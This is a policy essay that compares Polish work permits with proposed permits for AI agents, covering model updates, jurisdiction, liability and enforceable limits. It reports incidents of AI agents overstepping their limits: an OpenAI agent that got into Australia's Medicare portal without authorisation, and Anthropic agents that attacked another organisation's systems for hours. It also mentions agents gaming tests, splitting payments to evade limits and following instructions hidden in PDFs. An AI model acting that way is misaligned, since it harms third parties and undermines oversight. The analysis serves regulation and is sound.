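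Copies make the authority's work easier in one respect, even though they may appear and vanish within an afternoon. A test of the invoice agent is evidence about every instance that starts from the same model, instructions and tools, whereas a governor who examines Ana's case learns nothing about the next applicant. The evidence weakens if the instances keep memories. An instance that has worked with a supplier for six months may have stored a note that the supplier's invoices never need checking, which a fresh copy would not have. An operator can limit this by deleting the memories regularly or having a person review them.

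### When an update changes the worker

Polish law lets an employer rename a job without a new permit if the duties stay the same. This works because the worker also stays the same.

A software agent can keep its name and duties while the model that does the work is replaced. If the developer switches the invoice agent to a different model, it is still called "the invoice agent" and still handles supplier invoices, so the Polish rule would allow the change without a new permit. The equivalent for a human job would be to send a different person to the warehouse under Ana's permit, which the law forbids because the permit names her.

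Shajari lists many other parts of an agent that can change, including its instructions, tools, settings, memory, learned skills and sub-agents. In some research systems, the agent revises its own instructions and skills as it works, so a change may happen without anyone on the operator's staff making it. The agent's identity and credentials can stay the same through all these changes. Shajari argues that if a change affects the reasons for granting the agent authority, having the same identity is not enough for it to keep that authority. The operator would need evidence about the agent in its current form.

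If every change required a new permit, however, the authority would receive applications every day and the operator would delay useful repairs. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. Suppose the firm changes one word in the instruction "ask a supervisor about unknown suppliers", replacing "unknown" with "suspicious". The model now has to decide which suppliers look suspicious instead of just looking for their names in the firm's records. A new model may also score higher overall but be worse at reading Polish tax numbers.

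The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with this by requiring a new assessment when a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system still meets the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A firm that merely uses a high-risk system takes on the developer's legal duties if it makes such a change.

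This test suits software better than the Polish rule does, because it covers the effects of a change as well as the duties. But in practice the developer is the first to judge those effects, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to decide that its update was minor. An invoice agent would also normally fall outside the high-risk category, so the rule would not apply to it.

The US Food and Drug Administration settles more of the question in advance. Under a law passed in 2022, the maker of a medical device can ask the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan". For AI software, the plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and the benefits and risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans might plan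 to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, and to release the new version only if it found at least as many strokes as the old one in a fixed set of test scans. The plan would not cover using the software to look for tumours.

Similarly, under the EU law, changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial if the developer set them out in the original assessment.

A permit for the invoice agent could combine these approaches with the Polish employer's duty to notify the governor.

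| Change | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| New name, same model, instructions and tools | Notify the authority within seven days |
| New version of the same model, or edited instructions | Run the agreed tests, then notify the authority and attach the results |
| Urgent security repair | Install it at once and run the tests afterwards |
| New tool that can pay, delete or send information outside the firm | Obtain approval before using it |
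| Model from a different developer | Obtain approval before using it |

The security exception is necessary because an operator that waited for approval would leave a known weakness open to attackers. Changes to tools are the easiest to detect. Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, a scheme in which a tool's provider signs each version of the tool's description and declares the permissions the tool needs. If someone later altered the description, the signature would no longer match.

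The tests have to be large enough to find a problem. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an update has doubled the error rate from 1 to 2 per cent, the firm would need to run about 2,300 invoices through each version. A human clerk could not sit an examination of that length every month, but software can finish it overnight, so it is reasonable to require frequent retesting when the software changes often. The authority should keep some of the test invoices secret, or the developer could adjust the agent to pass the test without making it more reliable.

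An operator can test an update only if it knows about it. The Warsaw firm does not control the model behind its agent, so the permit system would need to make the developer announce model changes. It could also require the developer to keep the old version available for a few weeks, so that the firm could switch back if the new one failed.

An agent can also become unsuitable without any update. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. If prices start to swing violently, the test is weak evidence of how the agent will perform. The operator could cut its trading limit, or let it only recommend trades until conditions settle. An invoice agent might become unsuitable because of a new kind of fraud or a change in tax law. Polish law is a better guide here, because it requires a governor to revoke a permit when the circumstances behind the decision have changed.

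### Three places where an agent can be

While Ana works in a Polish warehouse, she, her employer and the results of her work are all in Poland. An agent's location can mean where the computer running it is, where its operator has its business, or where its actions take effect. A firm in Warsaw could run its invoice agent on a computer in Ireland and use it to pay a supplier in Singapore.

Existing permits define location in different ways. Poland records the employer's address, California approves the roads, and Utah considers where the patient and the pharmacy are.

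The Australian government had to deal with all three meanings in 2026, when an agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then got into the Medicare statistics portal, which is run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

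The direct harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data consisted of aggregated medical statistics and no individual's medical data was involved. He still called the delay in reporting the breach unacceptable.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It used the agency's address for public reports of security problems, and staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not hear of the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in New York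 on 23 September.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures for malicious attacks were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. A reporting duty would therefore have to specify who receives the report as well as the deadline. Utah's newer medical pilots have both, with a 24-hour limit for reporting severe events and a named office to receive the reports.

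Responsibility was unusually easy to trace, because OpenAI was both developer and operator, and nobody outside the company had given the agent its task or chosen its permissions. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products.

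Cory Alpert, a researcher on AI and democracy, argues in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that a company's home country is a less reliable guide to how its AI will behave abroad than governments had assumed. In this case, software from OpenAI, an American company, broke into an American ally's system, though nothing suggests that the American government ordered the intrusion, and OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either.

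### What either country's law could do

Australia's Criminal Code and the American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, both require a guilty state of mind, which was a bigger obstacle to a prosecution than distance. The Australian code covers unauthorised access from abroad if the result occurs in Australia, and the American act covers many computers outside the United States.

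In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie could not say whether anyone had committed an offence, but pointed to the Australian crime of unauthorised access to restricted data. An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot have intent or knowledge in law. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it had the intent or knowledge, which Hattie thought would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator had neither directed nor foreseen. OpenAI told the magazine that its models had taken "actions we did not intend".

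Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute anyway, arguing that OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach. This is a strong argument that the company was careless, but carelessness is not enough under a law that requires intent.

Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). When a reporter asked in November whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. In the United States, the requirement of human intent also makes charges difficult. In mid-October, Mills's *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026) reported that California's attorney general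 was making inquiries but prosecutors had not charged OpenAI.

Even a conviction in Australia might have been hard to enforce if the company had kept its money and managers elsewhere, because American courts generally do not collect another country's criminal fines. The review recommends that Australia keep encouraging the leading AI firms to set up research, training and safety work there, because that would give it more leverage over them.

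Likewise, permits should be overseen by the authority in the place where the agent's actions take effect, because people there bear the harm. The operator should also have a representative in that country who can receive orders, and insurance or assets there to pay claims. The EU already requires many foreign companies that handle Europeans' personal data to appoint a representative. The computer's location should matter only for particular purposes, such as keeping patient records within reach of a court or letting the police preserve evidence.

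One practical objection to basing permits on effects is that an agent comparing hotel prices may visit websites in 30 countries in a minute, and its operator could not obtain 30 permits first. Each country could instead require permits only for actions with serious consequences, such as prescriptions or payments above a certain sum. A local bank or pharmacy could then check the permit before completing the action. Countries could also recognise one another's approvals, although a country with strict rules would want to know how the others test agents.

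A permit of that kind would not have stopped the Medicare breach, since the agent was supposed to be doing research. A rule that took effect when a company released a product would not have covered the breach either, because OpenAI had not released the model. California's permits for testing driverless cars are a more useful precedent because they apply before a company sells a ride. A similar rule could require a developer to show how it will contain and monitor an experimental agent before connecting it to the open internet.

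### Who should pay for an agent's mistakes

A foreigner who works outside a Polish permit can face a fine, lose the job or have to leave the country. An invoice agent has no salary or right of residence to lose. The nearest equivalent of deterrence is for a developer to train the model to be less likely to break the law. But training costs money, and a company may do too little of it unless it would have to pay for the harm, so the penalty has to fall on a person or an organisation.

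The economist Gary Becker set out the basic arithmetic of deterrence in 1968. If a firm weighs only costs and gains, a fine deters it when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities catch the firm, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the firm gains from the breach. Suppose an operator saves €1 an invoice by dropping a required human check on 20,000 invoices a year. It gains €20,000. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, only a fine above €400,000 will deter it. Poland's maximum fine for giving foreigners work illegally is about €12,000, which would not deter this operator even if inspectors caught it every time.

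Records can reduce the fine needed to deter violations. If the accounting system logs every approval and an inspector can read the log, the chance of detection may approach 100 per cent, and a fine just above €20,000 would then be enough. Few labour inspectors have such a complete record of what happened in a warehouse.

A fine for software should depend on the number of improper actions, the damage or the size of the company, rather than the number of copies. Poland sets a minimum fine of 3,000 zlotys for each foreigner who works illegally. If an authority applied this rule to each copy of an agent, an operator that split 1,000 invoices among 1,000 copies would owe at least 3 million zlotys, while one that gave them all to a single copy could owe as little as 3,000 for the same harm.

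There are good reasons to make the operator pay, since it chose the task, the access and the amount of supervision, and it benefits from the work. Employers in many countries are already liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of the job. *capability is not culpability*, a personal blog post about an OpenAI incident, applies the same principle to agents, arguing that whoever gives the instruction should be responsible for what the agent does within the task. If the Warsaw firm lets its agent pay unknown suppliers without a check, the developer should not have to cover the loss.

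The operator may know very little about the model, however. A bakery with three employees cannot find out whether an invoice agent will obey instructions hidden in a PDF, and it may go bankrupt before it can compensate anyone. The developer is better placed to find such a fault and can repair it for every customer at once. The Australian review similarly says that AI developers know the most about their models' capabilities, behaviour and emerging risks.

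If developers paid for everything, they would have to charge careful customers for the mistakes of reckless ones. Customers would also have less reason to supervise their agents. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw their copies.

Governments are considering different answers. In November, Australia's government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One idea in its review is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company that developed a model that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The American bill that Mills describes, by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would extend the hacking statute to "AI agent operators". Either approach could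 cover OpenAI's conduct in June, since OpenAI was both developer and operator. They would lead to different results for the invoice agent, whose developer and operator are separate companies.

Australia's proposed offence would deal with the problem Hattie identified, because a prosecutor could prove that the company failed to take reasonable steps without proving that anybody intended the break-in. Australia has used this approach for foreign bribery since 2024. But an offence aimed only at developers would miss an operator that gave a well-made agent far too much access. The Australian plans are also at an early stage. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they set no start date and call only for officials to consider compulsory reporting.

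After a separate OpenAI incident in July, an expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) wanted common standards for every organisation that designs, tests or operates such systems. That is fair to the companies, but a victim might have to work out which of them was at fault. The law could make the operator compensate the victim first, then let it recover the money from the developer if the fault lay in the model. A supplier that lost money because of the invoice agent would need to sue only the Warsaw firm, which it already knows. This would work only if the developer had to share its records and could not use its standard contract to exclude all liability. Small operators would also need insurance, which would give insurers a reason to ask how those operators supervise their agents.

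### Which limits software can enforce

A factory cannot easily stop Ana from walking over to a packing machine, but a bank can reject an agent's payment before any money moves. For limits that can be enforced in advance like this, prevention is better than a fine because it works even if the operator is bankrupt.

Enforcement also depends on what a machine can observe. Shajari warns that a requirement written into an agent's rules is not a guaranteed protection if no system can reliably observe or enforce it, and says that many social and ethical requirements are of this kind. For example, a bank can check a payment against a €5,000 limit, but it has no comparable test for whether an email to a supplier is misleading.

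A system can check some limits only if it has a record of enough of the agent's actions. An agent with a €5,000 limit could pay a €9,000 invoice in two parts of €4,500. A program that checks each payment separately will allow both, while one that keeps a record of earlier payments can add them up. But if the second payment goes through another bank, a program at the first bank will have no record of it. Zhou and Zhang make this point about checks on sequences of actions in general. They also recommend that tests cover the unauthorised actions an agent could have taken as well as the ones it took. An invoice agent that has never opened the personnel files may have been unable to, or may not have tried.

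A plausible limit, such as a list of approved websites, might not have prevented the Medicare incident. OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending, and the portal offers public statistics on that subject, so a sensible list might have included the portal. Walsh suggested disconnecting the computer from the internet. OpenAI could then have supplied copies of the public data, and the agent would have had no route to anything else. But an agent in such a test learns nothing about working on the live internet, which many customers will want it to do.

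A record of an agent's actions can stop the agent only if a person or system acts on it. According to Alpert, agents belonging to Anthropic attacked another organisation's systems in August and continued for hours after the company's own logs showed that the target was outside their instructions. An automatic stop linked to those logs could have ended the attack much sooner.

A permit for an agent should therefore state which system enforces each limit. The bank, for example, would enforce a maximum payment of €5,000. No such system enforces a rule against misleading suppliers, so the permit should name the person at the firm who checks the agent's emails and is responsible for them.
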